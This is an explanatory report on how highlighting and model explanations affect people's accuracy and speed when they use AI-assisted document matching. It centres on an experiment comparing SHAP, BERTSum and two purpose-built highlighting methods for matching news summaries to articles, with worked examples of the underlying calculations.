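# Effects of Model Explanations on Human Accuracy in AI-Assisted Document Matching

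## How people and models match documents together

Document matching is the task of finding the text in a collection that best fits a given text. The given text is the query document, and the texts that might fit it are candidate documents. For example, when an editor looks for someone to review a new paper, the paper is the query and each possible reviewer's publications are a candidate. In many organisations, software now does the first part of the search and a person does the last. The person often sees little more than a number beside each candidate, so researchers have asked whether explaining the number, or helping with the reading in some other way, would lead to better choices.

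People and models divide the work in much the same way across fields. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, describe a model that gives every candidate in a large pool an affinity score, which measures its similarity to the query, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A person with limited time then reads those few and chooses. Kim and colleagues keep a person involved because some mistakes are too serious to leave the decision to a model, and because an expert often knows things that help them improve on the model's ranking.

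At the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the editor in charge of a paper sees all reviewers without a conflict of interest, ranked by affinity score. The editor can click through to their publications and must assign three of them. Hiring works similarly. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and since 2023 a recommender system has shown its recruiters a list of candidates for each open job. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the recruiters assess that list and then search the database themselves to add to it.

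In plagiarism checking, a person has to confirm or reject a match rather than pick the best one. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of a large artificial intelligence conference looked for papers also submitted elsewhere, or twice to the same conference. With 22,423 manuscripts under review, nobody could read every suspicious pair. A model scored pairs of papers with a shared author on the similarity of their titles and abstracts. A large language model then graded the pairs that scored at least 0.9 by how far their full texts overlapped, and people read the worst cases. Unless the two papers were identical, three readers had to agree before the conference rejected one. The checks led to 141 rejections, but the organisers had no time to read more pairs, so they believe the true number of violations is much higher.

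In the experiments on explanations, people choose among the candidates that the model shortlisted. Helping them read the shortlist cannot bring back a good candidate that the model dropped.

### From two texts to one number

To compare texts by arithmetic, software first turns each of them into a vector. A vector is simply a list of numbers, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, and one can picture it as a point in space or as an arrow to that point. The simplest recipe counts words. Suppose the abstract of an astronomy paper contains the word "galaxy" four times and "dust" three times, and ignore every other word. Its vector is (4, 3), an arrow that runs four steps to the right and three steps up. Each reviewer's publications give another arrow. Texts that use the two words in similar proportions have arrows that point in similar directions, and cosine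 similarity measures how closely the directions agree:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the query's vector and c is the candidate's. The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the first numbers of the two lists together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the two results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, which come from Pythagoras' theorem. The paper's arrow has length √(4² + 3²) = 5. The scores for three invented reviewers are as follows.

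| Reviewer | Counts of "galaxy" and "dust" | Dot product with (4, 3) | Length of arrow | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 6) | 32 + 18 = 50 | 10 | 50 / (5 × 10) = 1.00 |
| B | (3, 4) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 5 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| C | (0, 5) | 0 + 15 = 15 | 5 | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |

Reviewer A's counts are twice the paper's, but A still scores 1 because only the direction of the arrow matters, not its length. Otherwise, reviewers with long publication lists would score higher just for having written more. For this reason, *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) scaled all its vectors to the same length before comparing 379 astronomers with 435 proposals for telescope time. Scores based on word counts range from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1. Vectors that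 contain negative numbers can produce scores as low as −1.

Word counts miss paraphrases, so a paper about "cars" and a reviewer who writes about "automobiles" appear to have nothing in common. Many current systems therefore use embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The network assigns a vector to each word or word fragment, refines these vectors through a series of layers that take the surrounding words into account, and combines them into a single vector of fixed size, for example by averaging. Systems still compare vectors with the cosine formula, but each vector now has hundreds of numbers that need not stand for particular words, so nobody can tell from them why a score is high. Much of the demand for explanations of affinity scores comes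 from this problem.

In the matching systems described here, the order of the candidates is more informative than the size of their scores. *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*, a help page from the conference platform OpenReview, defines affinity scores as numbers between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a good match. In the duplicate check that Wagstaff and colleagues ran, OpenReview rescaled each batch of scores to the range from 0 to 1, so 0.9 marked the start of the top tenth of that batch's range and had no fixed meaning across batches. Amado Olivo and colleagues found that one embedding model gave every pairing of astronomer and proposal at least 0.75, while a method that uses weighted word counts never went above 0.50. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes that some hiring tools don't use vectors and instead take the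 score from a large language model's recommendation.

### Why candidates on the same topic score alike

Even the order becomes unreliable when the candidates are close. In the example of reviewers A and B, the paper might really be about polarised light from dust in galaxies, with the word "polarisation" appearing once in its abstract. Only B has written about polarisation, so B is the right reviewer. With a third entry counting that word, the paper's vector is (4, 3, 1), A's is (8, 6, 0) and B's is (3, 4, 1). A still scores higher, at about 0.98 to B's 0.96, because "galaxy" and "dust" account for nearly all of both scores.

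Embeddings have the same weakness. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) used a language model to produce two variants of each of about 83,000 passages: a near-copy with one fact changed (such as beryllium in place of magnesium) and a rewrite in other words that kept every fact. On the 8,327 cases held out for testing, a small embedding model gave the false near-copies an average similarity to the original of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. The false version scored higher in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their similarity somewhat, but even the quarter with the least padding scored 0.12 lower on average than the near-copies. After Adeola trained the model further on examples of this kind, the faithful version scored higher in 29% of cases, up from less than 1%.

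Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave thirteen models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The right answer got the higher score about 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Models can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two long, nearly identical sentences still have a similarity of 0.98 after one is negated.

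These cases were chosen to be difficult, and a scorer separating astronomers from chemists will do much better. Real assignments fall in between. Amado Olivo and colleagues argue that embeddings blur the differences between neighbouring specialisms. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* reports that scoring methods put two papers in the wrong order for a reviewer in 12–30% of easy cases and 36–43% of hard ones.

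Kim and colleagues included both situations in their experiment, in which people chose which of three news articles matched a summary. When the articles covered different topics, the correct one always had the highest affinity score. When they shared a topic and differed only in small details, the correct one had the highest score 33.3% of the time, no better than chance. On these questions, people have to find the deciding detail by reading, and any benefit from extra help should be largest.

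### An account of the score, a summary, a pointer

Assistive information is anything the decision maker sees beyond the documents and their affinity scores. People often call all of it "explanation", but it covers at least three different things.

A model explanation shows why the model gave a candidate its score. The usual form is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, a widely used method, does this for each word or word fragment. In the astronomy example, reviewer B's dot product with the paper is 25, of which "galaxy" contributes 12, "dust" 12 and "polarisation" 1. If software shaded the words in proportion, the one word that determines the right match would be almost unshaded. The shading would still be correct, because that word contributed almost nothing to the score. Real attribution methods calculate the shares in more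 elaborate ways, but they also explain the model's output rather than the right answer.

Opitz and colleagues point out that a similarity score arises from the interaction of two texts, so an attribution should credit pairs of words, one from each text. An attribution that marks single words in the candidate doesn't show which query words they interacted with.

A summary instead describes what a candidate is about. Some summarisers write new sentences, which may include things that aren't in the document, and others extract a few existing sentences. An ordinary summariser uses only the candidate, so the summary of Reviewer B's work would be the same whichever paper needed a reviewer. It would very likely mention galaxies and dust, but whether it mentioned polarisation would depend on how prominent the subject is in B's work, not on how much it matters for this paper.

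Task-specific highlighting addresses the remaining question of *where this candidate deals with the things in the query*. It marks the candidate's passages that correspond to passages in the query, whether or not the matching model relied on them. For the paper on polarised light, it should mark B's sentence on polarisation, but A's publications contain no good counterpart. The software may well use its own similarity scores to find these passages, but it compares individual sentences, so surrounding text is less likely to obscure a single detail. It can mark the wrong sentence, and it does not explain the affinity score.

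In some systems, the same display can explain the score and point to matching passages. Opitz and colleagues describe ColBERT, a search model that finds the best match in the candidate document for each word of the query, then adds up the strengths of these matches to get the score. Displaying the matches shows both where the texts correspond and where the score came from, although the network has already blended each word with its context. When a model compresses each document into one vector, a display that explains the score can differ completely from one that points to matching passages.

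### How experiments test the help

In these experiments, accuracy is the share of decisions that match the ground truth, meaning the answer the experimenters count as correct. Amado Olivo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewer assignment has no objective ground truth. This is one reason to use stand-in tasks, such as matching a summary to its article, where experimenters can ensure that exactly one answer is correct. Decision time is the number of seconds a person takes to decide one item. Perceived helpfulness is how useful people say the assistance was, which may not match its effect on accuracy or decision time.

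Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, so experimenters can only observe it on items where the model errs. In a test with only easy matches, a person who always accepted the model's top-ranked candidate would score as well as an expert.

To tell whether assistance affects accuracy or time, researchers compare assisted participants with a control group, which does the same task without the assistance being tested. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the control group saw the documents and the affinity scores but no highlights. Random assignment keeps fast or careful readers from systematically ending up in one group. Researchers can also pre-register a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable comparison afterwards. Kim and colleagues pre-registered tests of accuracy for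 the questions whose candidates share a topic but not for the easy questions, so their results on the easy questions deserve somewhat less weight.

Studies test two expected benefits of explanations. The first is that they help people catch the model's errors. An editor who can see that reviewer A's high score comes only from the words "galaxy" and "dust" may notice that polarisation is missing and look further down the list. The second is that they save reading time, because highlights or a summary direct the reader to a few sentences of a long document. Time is a concern in practice. Kim and colleagues cite recruiters who complained that overly general matches forced them to go through more profiles by hand.

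Explanations could plausibly help people catch a model's errors and save them time, but these two benefits can conflict. People have to read the candidate documents closely to catch an error, and they save time mostly by reading less of them. If the wrong sentences are highlighted, a person could finish sooner and miss the error.

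## Matching summaries to news articles: the task and the four kinds of highlighting

Journal editors are expensive to recruit for an experiment, so Kim and colleagues built a simpler task from news stories, which most people can follow. In their experiment, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2023, each participant saw a short summary (the query document) and three news articles (the candidate documents) and had to pick the article that the summary came from.

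The texts came from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles, each with a few human-written bullet points covering the main news. Researchers mostly use it to train and test summarisation software. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019) gives an average length of 761 words for CNN articles and 653 for *Daily Mail* articles, with summaries of about 50 words. Three articles of typical length total about 2,000 words and would take eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Participants had three minutes per question before the next one appeared automatically, so with articles of that length they could not read everything and had to decide where to look.

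Each article came with an affinity score, the cosine similarity between its vector and the summary's. The vectors came from DistilBART, a language model already trained to write summaries using the same collection.

### Making sure that only one article fits

To build each question, Kim and colleagues took a summary and its article from the collection and treated that article as the ground truth. They used the two other articles with the highest affinity scores for the summary as wrong candidates, to imitate a real shortlist. When the collection held several reports on one event, the wrong candidates could be very similar to the right one, and sometimes they fitted the summary just as well.

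One such question concerns Calbuco, a volcano in Chile. The original summary covered two eruptions in one week, ash about 23½ inches deep, an alert for two towns and a 12-mile exclusion zone. All of this was in the source article but also in the other two, an earlier report on the second eruption and a later report on a third, weaker one.

Kim and colleagues fixed these cases by hand. They looked for something that only the source article contained and added it to the summary. The edited Calbuco summary has three sentences:

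1. The volcano has erupted twice in 24 hours.
2. The authorities have issued a red alert for popular destinations such as Puerto Montt and Puerto Varas.
3. Volcanic flows have raised river levels, and thousands of residents have had to leave as a precaution.

The red alert appears in all three articles and the double eruption in at least two, so neither detail is enough to identify the source article. Only the source article mentions the rising rivers, and it does so in a single sentence. A participant who misses that sentence has little other evidence for choosing the right article.

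The Calbuco question is hard because its candidate articles share a topic. In an easy question the topics differ, so a glance at each article is usually enough. Kim and colleagues classified the questions by inspecting them, and gave each participant 4 easy and 12 hard ones in random order. The article with the highest affinity score was correct in every easy question but only a third of the hard ones, so someone who always picked it would get about 8 of the 16 questions right without reading anything. The scores were also closer together on the hard questions, from which a careful participant could have inferred that they were of little use there.

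### Four ways to mark an article

There were four groups besides the control group, and each saw articles with coloured highlights generated by a different method. SHAP and BERTSum are general tools developed by other researchers. Kim and colleagues designed the other two methods, Co-occurrence and Semantic, for this task. On the hard questions, SHAP and BERTSum lowered accuracy, while Co-occurrence and Semantic raised it.

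| Method | Texts it uses | What it marks in each article | Is the river sentence clearly visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Summary and article | Words that raised or lowered the affinity score | No |
| BERTSum | Article only | Three sentences that sum up the article | No |
| Co-occurrence | Summary and article | Three sentences for each summary sentence, chosen by shared wording | Yes |
| Semantic | Summary and article | Three sentences for each summary sentence, chosen by similar meaning | Yes |

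The last column describes the source article in the Calbuco question. Kim and colleagues chose this question as an illustration and do not report how often each method marked the deciding detail across all the questions.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the words

SHAP bases each word's credit on how much the affinity score changes when the word is visible rather than hidden. But that change can depend on which other words are visible. For example, "volcano" may raise the score a lot when the rest of the article is hidden, but much less when "Calbuco" and "eruption" are also visible.

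Lundberg and Lee (2017) solved this in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* with Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining the team, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

Suppose an article has two words. Its affinity score is 0.50 with both words hidden, 0.70 with only the first visible, 0.55 with only the second visible, and 0.80 with both visible. The words can be revealed in two orders.

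| Order in which the words appear | Added by the first word | Added by the second word |
|---|---|---|
| First word, then second | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Second word, then first | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.075 |

The first word gets a credit of 0.225 and the second gets 0.075. Together they make 0.30, which is exactly the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. For an article of n words, the credit of word i is

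φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i, and |S| is the number of words in the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second bracket is the amount the score f rises when word i is added to S. With two words, S is either empty or contains the other word, and each case has weight ½, as in the table.

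Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division of credit meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, its credit must not fall. These conditions make SHAP a principled way to describe a model, but none of them concerns whether the description helps anyone choose between documents.

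An example from SHAP's documentation (*Using custom functions and tokenizers*) shows the difference. A model that detects emotions gave a high score for sadness to the text "i didnt feel humiliated". The score rose from −1.84 with every word hidden to 5.63 with every word visible. The word "humiliated" got a credit of 6.54, while "didnt" got −0.09. The credits add up correctly and show that the model almost ignored the negation. That would be useful to a developer looking for faults in the model, but a bright mark on "humiliated" could easily mislead someone who only wanted to know whether the writer was sad.

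Calculating exact credits for a news article is impossible in practice because each additional word doubles the number of sets, and a 700-word article has more than 10²¹⁰ sets. Software therefore approximates the credits. One method in SHAP's software arranges the words in a hierarchy of groups, then divides the credit among the groups and within them, so the computation grows only with the square of the number of words. SHAP hides a word by replacing it with a placeholder, so most of the scores behind the credits are for texts with gaps that nobody would write. Kim and colleagues used the software's default settings.

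In the experiment, cyan marked the words that raised an article's affinity score and pink marked those that lowered it, with darker shades for larger credits. In the Calbuco article, the sentence about the rivers didn't stand out. This is unsurprising because the credits divide up a single score for the whole article, and the river sentence is a small part of it, like "polarisation" in the astronomy example. Each set of credits also explains only one article's score, but a participant needs to know how the three articles differ.

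Kim and colleagues considered two other attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradients. They compared each method's credits with random ones and chose SHAP because its credits differed most from random, by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.64 for each of the others. They also looked at the highlights and found SHAP's the most meaningful. This was a reasonable way to choose one representative, but credits can be far from random and still not help with the task. Of the three methods, the experiment tested only SHAP on people, so the other two could have done better or worse.

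### BERTSum: three sentences, whatever the question

BERTSum is an extractive summariser, meaning that it copies sentences from the article. Kim and colleagues preferred this type because it cannot invent details. Liu and Lapata built BERTSum on BERT, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of language from a large collection of text. The software puts a marker before each sentence and runs the article through BERT, which produces a vector for each sentence. Two further layers adjust each vector using the others, and a final step turns it into a score between 0 and 1, so a sentence's score depends partly on the rest of the article. The software selects the three highest-scoring sentences, skipping any that repeats three consecutive words from a sentence it has already selected.

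The network learned its scoring from the human-written summaries in CNN/DailyMail. For each training article, an algorithm found the sentences that together overlapped most with the human summary, and training raised the scores of those sentences. The resulting summaries are good by the usual standards. Liu and Lapata had people answer questions about the main content of news articles from a summary alone. Answers based on BERTSum's selections scored 58.9 out of 100, compared with 42.5 for answers based on the article's first three sentences.

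In the matching experiment, participants saw the three sentences BERTSum selected highlighted in one solid colour. BERTSum never received the summary that participants were trying to match, and it left out the Calbuco article's sentence about the rivers.

The way Kim and colleagues edited their summaries made such omissions more likely. BERTSum had learned to select what human summarisers consider important, so it often left out the kind of detail they leave out. In questions with edited summaries, the deciding detail tended to be one that a human summariser had already omitted. The rivers, for example, could be added to the Calbuco summary because the original did not mention them. BERTSum would have done better with unedited summaries, but the test was not unfair, because real matching often depends on minor details.

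Article length may also have caused some omissions. Liu and Lapata cut off each CNN/DailyMail article after 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Kim and colleagues kept the software's default settings, so the software probably could not select sentences near the end of a long article.

### Co-occurrence and Semantic: looking up each summary sentence

The two purpose-built methods are forms of task-specific highlighting. Kim and colleagues reasoned that participants have to check whether every detail in the summary is also in the article, so the highlights should link each summary sentence to the parts of the article where participants can check it.

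Both methods split the article into sentences and compare each with the first sentence of the summary. They highlight the three most similar sentences in pink, with a darker shade for greater similarity. They do the same in blue for the second summary sentence and in yellow for the third. Within the highlighted sentences, the darkest shade marks phrases that appear word for word in the summary. A participant working on the Calbuco question could therefore read only the yellow sentences in each article to find out about the rivers.

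The methods differ in how they measure similarity. Co-occurrence uses ROUGE-L, one of a family of measures that Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence of two sentences, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Other words may come in between. If the series has L words and the sentences have m and n words, then L/m is the share of the first sentence that it covers and L/n is the share of the second. The version that Kim and colleagues used, the F1 score, combines the two shares into

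F1 = 2L / (m + n)

The score is 1 for identical sentences and 0 for sentences with no words in common. Lin compares "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman". They share the series "police the gunman", so the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. For "the gunman kill police", the longest shared series is "the gunman", so the score is 0.50. The score therefore depends on who did what to whom, at least when the wording is similar.

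The river sentences show that this score can miss shared words when their order differs. The summary gives the cause first ("Volcanic flows made river levels to rise") and the evacuation second. The article gives the evacuation first and ends "after river levels rose due to volcanic flows". The sentences share ten words, including "river", "levels", "volcanic" and "flows". Because the order is reversed, the longest common subsequence is only four words, "residents evacuated as a", and includes none of the words about the river. The sentences have 17 and 21 words, so the score is 2 × 4 / (17 + 21) = 0.21.

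By the same calculation, the summary's sentence about the red alert scores 0.72 against its counterpart in the article, since the wording is nearly the same. The method therefore gives its highest score to a detail that all three articles share, and a much lower one to the detail that decides the question. It still works here because it picks the top three article sentences separately for each summary sentence. The river sentence is ranked only against the article's other sentences for similarity to the third summary sentence, and most of those have almost nothing in common with that summary sentence. The article's sentence about the red alert, for instance, scores only 0.06 against it.

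The Semantic method uses embeddings to recognise paraphrases such as "rose" for "made to rise". It follows *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which adapted BERT to produce one vector for each sentence. Averages of the original BERT's word vectors captured meaning poorly, so Reimers and Gurevych trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs. People had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The training adjusted the vectors until a simple classifier could predict the label from them.

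Reimers and Gurevych tested the result by comparing the cosine similarity of each sentence pair with human ratings of how closely the two sentences were related. Across seven sets of pairs, the average rank correlation rose from 0.55 before the extra training to 0.75 after it. Kim and colleagues used a compact model from the same software library, so these figures indicate how well the approach works, not how well their exact model performs.

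Sentence vectors can still fail to reflect a changed fact, as Adeola's near-copies showed. That matters less in this task, because the method only has to find the relevant sentence and the participant makes the comparison. For example, the article about Calbuco's third eruption has a sentence counting the eruptions. It is close in meaning to the summary's first sentence, so the Semantic method would probably mark it. The participant could then see that the numbers differ and rule the article out.

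Both methods highlight three article sentences for every summary sentence, even when the article contains nothing relevant. A participant could recognize these poor matches only by their paler yellow shade or by reading the sentences.

Besides choosing passages differently, the four displays differ in how much they highlight and how they use colour. For a three-sentence summary, the purpose-built methods highlight up to nine sentences per article, almost a third of a typical article, whereas BERTSum always highlights three. Only the purpose-built methods use colour to link each passage to a particular summary sentence. Some of their advantage could come from the extra highlights or the colour coding.

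SHAP's display differs again because it marks single words. Kim and colleagues considered running SHAP separately on each summary sentence, which would have made the comparison more even. They decided against it because the model's affinity score compares the article with the whole summary, and SHAP is meant to explain that score. The experiment therefore compares a display built for the task with the standard tools as people normally use them.

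### Participants, practice and pay

Kim and colleagues recruited 275 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They asked for equal numbers of men and women and accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 90% for earlier work. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five groups. Four people failed at least one of two attention-check questions, which left 271 for the analysis.

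Kim and colleagues planned for 55 people per group. They used data from pilot studies to simulate experiments of different sizes, and estimated that 55 per group would give them a better than 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points in mean accuracy between a highlighting group and the control group. They would probably have missed a real difference of five points.

Before starting, participants read instructions on what the highlights meant and how they might use them. They then tried two sample questions without a time limit and saw the correct answers with reasons. Any trouble they had with the SHAP highlights therefore came despite this introduction. But two questions are very little practice, and a recruiter or editor who used such a tool every day might learn to use it better.

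The base payment was $3.15, or an average of $12.07 an hour. Participants also earned a bonus for each correct answer, which shrank the longer they took. The amounts in cents below assume the base payment is split equally across the 16 questions, at about 20 cents each.

| Time taken for a correct answer | Bonus as a share of the question's base pay | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 50% | 10 cents |
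| 30 to 60 seconds | 40% | 8 cents |
| 60 to 90 seconds | 30% | 6 cents |
| 90 to 120 seconds | 20% | 4 cents |
| Over 120 seconds | None | 0 cents |

The bonuses rewarded accuracy within the study. A random guess within 30 seconds is right a third of the time and earns about 3 cents on average, while a correct answer within a minute earns 8 cents. But at $12.07 an hour, a minute is worth about 20 cents, twice the largest bonus for a question, so someone who could go straight on to another study at the same rate would lose money by spending an extra minute to make sure of an answer. The bonuses also stopped at two minutes, although the time limit was three. These incentives suit a test of whether highlights help people in a hurry, and they may have encouraged participants to rely on the highlights more than they would have with time to read.

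The pre-registered plan compared each of the four highlighting groups with the control group on accuracy in the hard questions. For each comparison, Kim and colleagues used a permutation test, which pools the participants of the two groups, randomly splits them into two new groups many times, and counts how often the new groups differ by at least as much as the real ones did. Running four tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, so they used a stricter threshold for each test, which kept the overall risk at 5%.

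## Matching summaries to news articles: what happened to accuracy and time

Without highlights, participants picked the right article for 46.6% of the hard questions. Kim and colleagues found that SHAP and BERTSum highlights lowered this share by about ten percentage points, while Semantic highlights raised it by twelve.

| Group | Accuracy on hard questions | Difference from control | Correct answers out of 12 | Reported p-value |
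|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 46.6% | – | 5.6 | – |
| SHAP | 35.2% | −11.4 points | 4.2 | 0.0016 |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | −9.9 points | 4.4 | 0.0056 |
| Co-occurrence | Between control and Semantic | Positive | Between 5.6 and 7.0 | 0.0030 |
| Semantic | 58.6% | +12.0 points | 7.0 | 0.0030 |

Kim and colleagues describe the Semantic result as a 26% increase relative to the control group's 46.6% accuracy. For one participant, that means about one and a half more correct answers out of twelve. Even with the best highlights, people chose the wrong article in two out of five hard questions.

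The control group was more accurate than the affinity scores, which ranked the right article first in only a third of these questions. People were improving on the model's ranking by reading. That advantage almost disappeared with SHAP or BERTSum highlights.

### Could the differences be chance?

Each p-value is the share of random regroupings in the planned permutation test that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. Researchers usually call a single result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With four independent tests, that threshold would produce at least one false positive almost 19% of the time. The Šidák correction finds the stricter threshold t that brings this risk back to 5%:

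1 − (1 − t)⁴ = 0.05, so t = 1 − 0.95^(1/4) ≈ 0.0127

Here (1 − t)⁴ is the chance that all four tests avoid a false positive. Keeping the threshold at 0.05 and replacing each p-value p with 1 − (1 − p)⁴ has the same effect. Kim and colleagues compare their p-values with 0.05, so they had probably adjusted them already. For example, a raw p-value of 0.0004 becomes 0.001599, the figure they report for SHAP. All four results are significant whether or not the reported p-values were adjusted, because the largest is below the stricter threshold of 0.0127.

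All four comparisons use the same control group, so an unusual control group would distort them all. But it couldn't explain both the harm from SHAP and the benefit from Semantic. If the control group contained very careful readers, for example, the harm would look too large and the benefit too small. The Semantic and SHAP groups also differ by 23.4 points, a comparison that doesn't depend on the control group.

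The size of each effect is less certain than its direction. Kim and colleagues planned the experiment assuming that individual accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. With about 54 people in each group, each difference would then be uncertain by roughly seven points either way. The data therefore cannot show whether SHAP was really worse than BERTSum, or Semantic better than Co-occurrence. None of the planned tests compared one kind of highlighting with another.

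On the easy questions, all five groups scored slightly below the 100% they would have got by always choosing the article with the highest affinity score. The differences between groups were small compared with their margins of error. Kim and colleagues did not test these differences, because extra tests would have required many more participants and they expected help to matter most on the hard questions. They suggest that a practical tool might first estimate a question's difficulty and then decide whether to show highlights. The benefit of such a tool would depend on how many of its users' questions are hard.

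### Time per question

The control group took 41.7 seconds on average to answer a hard question. The Semantic group was faster, at 32.9 seconds, as were participants with SHAP or Co-occurrence highlights. The BERTSum group was slower, at 48.9 seconds. The pattern was similar on the easy questions, where the control group took 34.4 seconds, the Semantic group 26.6 and the BERTSum group 36. Kim and colleagues report no significance tests for time, so a gap as small as the BERTSum group's extra 1.6 seconds on easy questions could well be due to chance.

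These averages are far below the three-minute limit. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 175 words in 42 seconds. The edited Calbuco summary is 45 words long, which leaves 130 words for three articles that typically total 2,000. Participants must have skimmed, probably encouraged by the bonuses for quick answers. A person who reads so little of each article depends heavily on the highlights to find the right part.

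Semantic highlights made people faster and more accurate. They spent about 56 seconds per correct answer (average time divided by accuracy), compared with 89 seconds in the control group and 133 with BERTSum.

SHAP also saved time, but its users gave fewer correct answers. This should not count as a partial success, because anyone can save time by reading less. Choosing the article with the highest affinity score takes a few seconds, and on the hard questions it would have been about as accurate as the SHAP group was. The averages don't show whether SHAP's users finished early because they trusted the shading or because they gave up on it.

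People using BERTSum were slower as well as less accurate, so haste does not explain their errors. Perhaps they read the highlighted sentences, couldn't decide from those alone, and then had to search the rest of the article.

### Why SHAP lowered accuracy

The harm has several plausible causes. Kim and colleagues point out that an explanation of a wrong affinity score amounts to a "justification" of the error. SHAP also explains each article's score separately, although the choice depends on how the articles differ. It shades many words, and its users were the most likely to say there were too many highlights. It can also leave the deciding detail unmarked, as it did with the rising rivers in the Calbuco article.

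The other groups help to narrow this down, because their highlights share some of these features and lack others.

| Method | Accuracy | Explains the affinity score | Treats each article separately | Marks a lot of text | River sentence hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Lower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BERTSum | Lower | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Co-occurrence | Higher | No | Yes | Yes | No |
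| Semantic | Higher | No | Yes | Yes | No |

BERTSum does not use the affinity scores and marks only three sentences per article, yet it lowered accuracy almost as much as SHAP did. Highlights can therefore reduce accuracy this much without justifying the score or being excessive in number. Heavy highlighting doesn't always do harm either, since Co-occurrence and Semantic can mark nine sentences per article. All four methods treat the articles separately, so that alone cannot explain the lower accuracy. It may still matter, because the colours of the purpose-built methods let people compare what each article contains on the same point, and SHAP's do not.

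Only the missing detail matches the results in every row, so it is the best-supported cause. But the last column describes a single question, and SHAP and BERTSum may have done harm for different reasons. A stronger test would be whether accuracy fell mainly on the questions where the highlights missed the deciding detail.

Research on other tasks also suggests that what highlights leave out matters. Ramírez and colleagues (2019), cited in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), found that good highlights saved time when people sorted texts into categories, while poor ones lowered accuracy. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared two ways of giving people evidence for checking a claim. With a fixed selection of sentences, they often could not reach a verdict, and 3% of their decisions were wrong. When they could read down a ranked list until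 they were satisfied, 1% were wrong. BERTSum's three sentences resemble the fixed selection, except that its users could also read the rest of the article.

There is some evidence that elaborate highlighting can slow people down. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), people checking text for errors took about 11% longer when different colours marked different kinds of warning than when all the highlights were one colour, and they were not measurably more accurate. Semantic's users were the fastest group even though they had three colours to interpret, so in this task the colours must have saved more time than they took up.

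### Did SHAP's users rely too much on the scores?

The SHAP group's 35.2% is close to the 33.3% that the affinity scores achieved on the hard questions. This could be because the shading persuaded people to trust the scores, but guessing would produce a similar result, since each question had three candidates.

Suppose the highest-scoring article is correct in 4 of 12 hard questions. A person who always follows the scores gets those 4 right and the other 8 wrong. A person who guesses gets about a third of each group right, which also totals about 4. Measuring accuracy separately for the two groups would distinguish these behaviors. Overreliance would raise accuracy where the scores were right and lower it where they were wrong, whereas guessing would lower both. Kim and colleagues report only the combined average.

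SHAP's users had high accuracy on easy questions, so they weren't guessing throughout, but they could answer those questions at a glance. BERTSum's results are another reason for caution, because its users were 36.7% accurate, also close to the accuracy of the scores, even though their highlights gave them no reason to trust the scores.

Overreliance remains plausible because other experiments have observed it more directly. Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with a limit of two minutes each. Half the answers were wrong. Some students saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the answer to the same facts in the question, while others saw no highlights.

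| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

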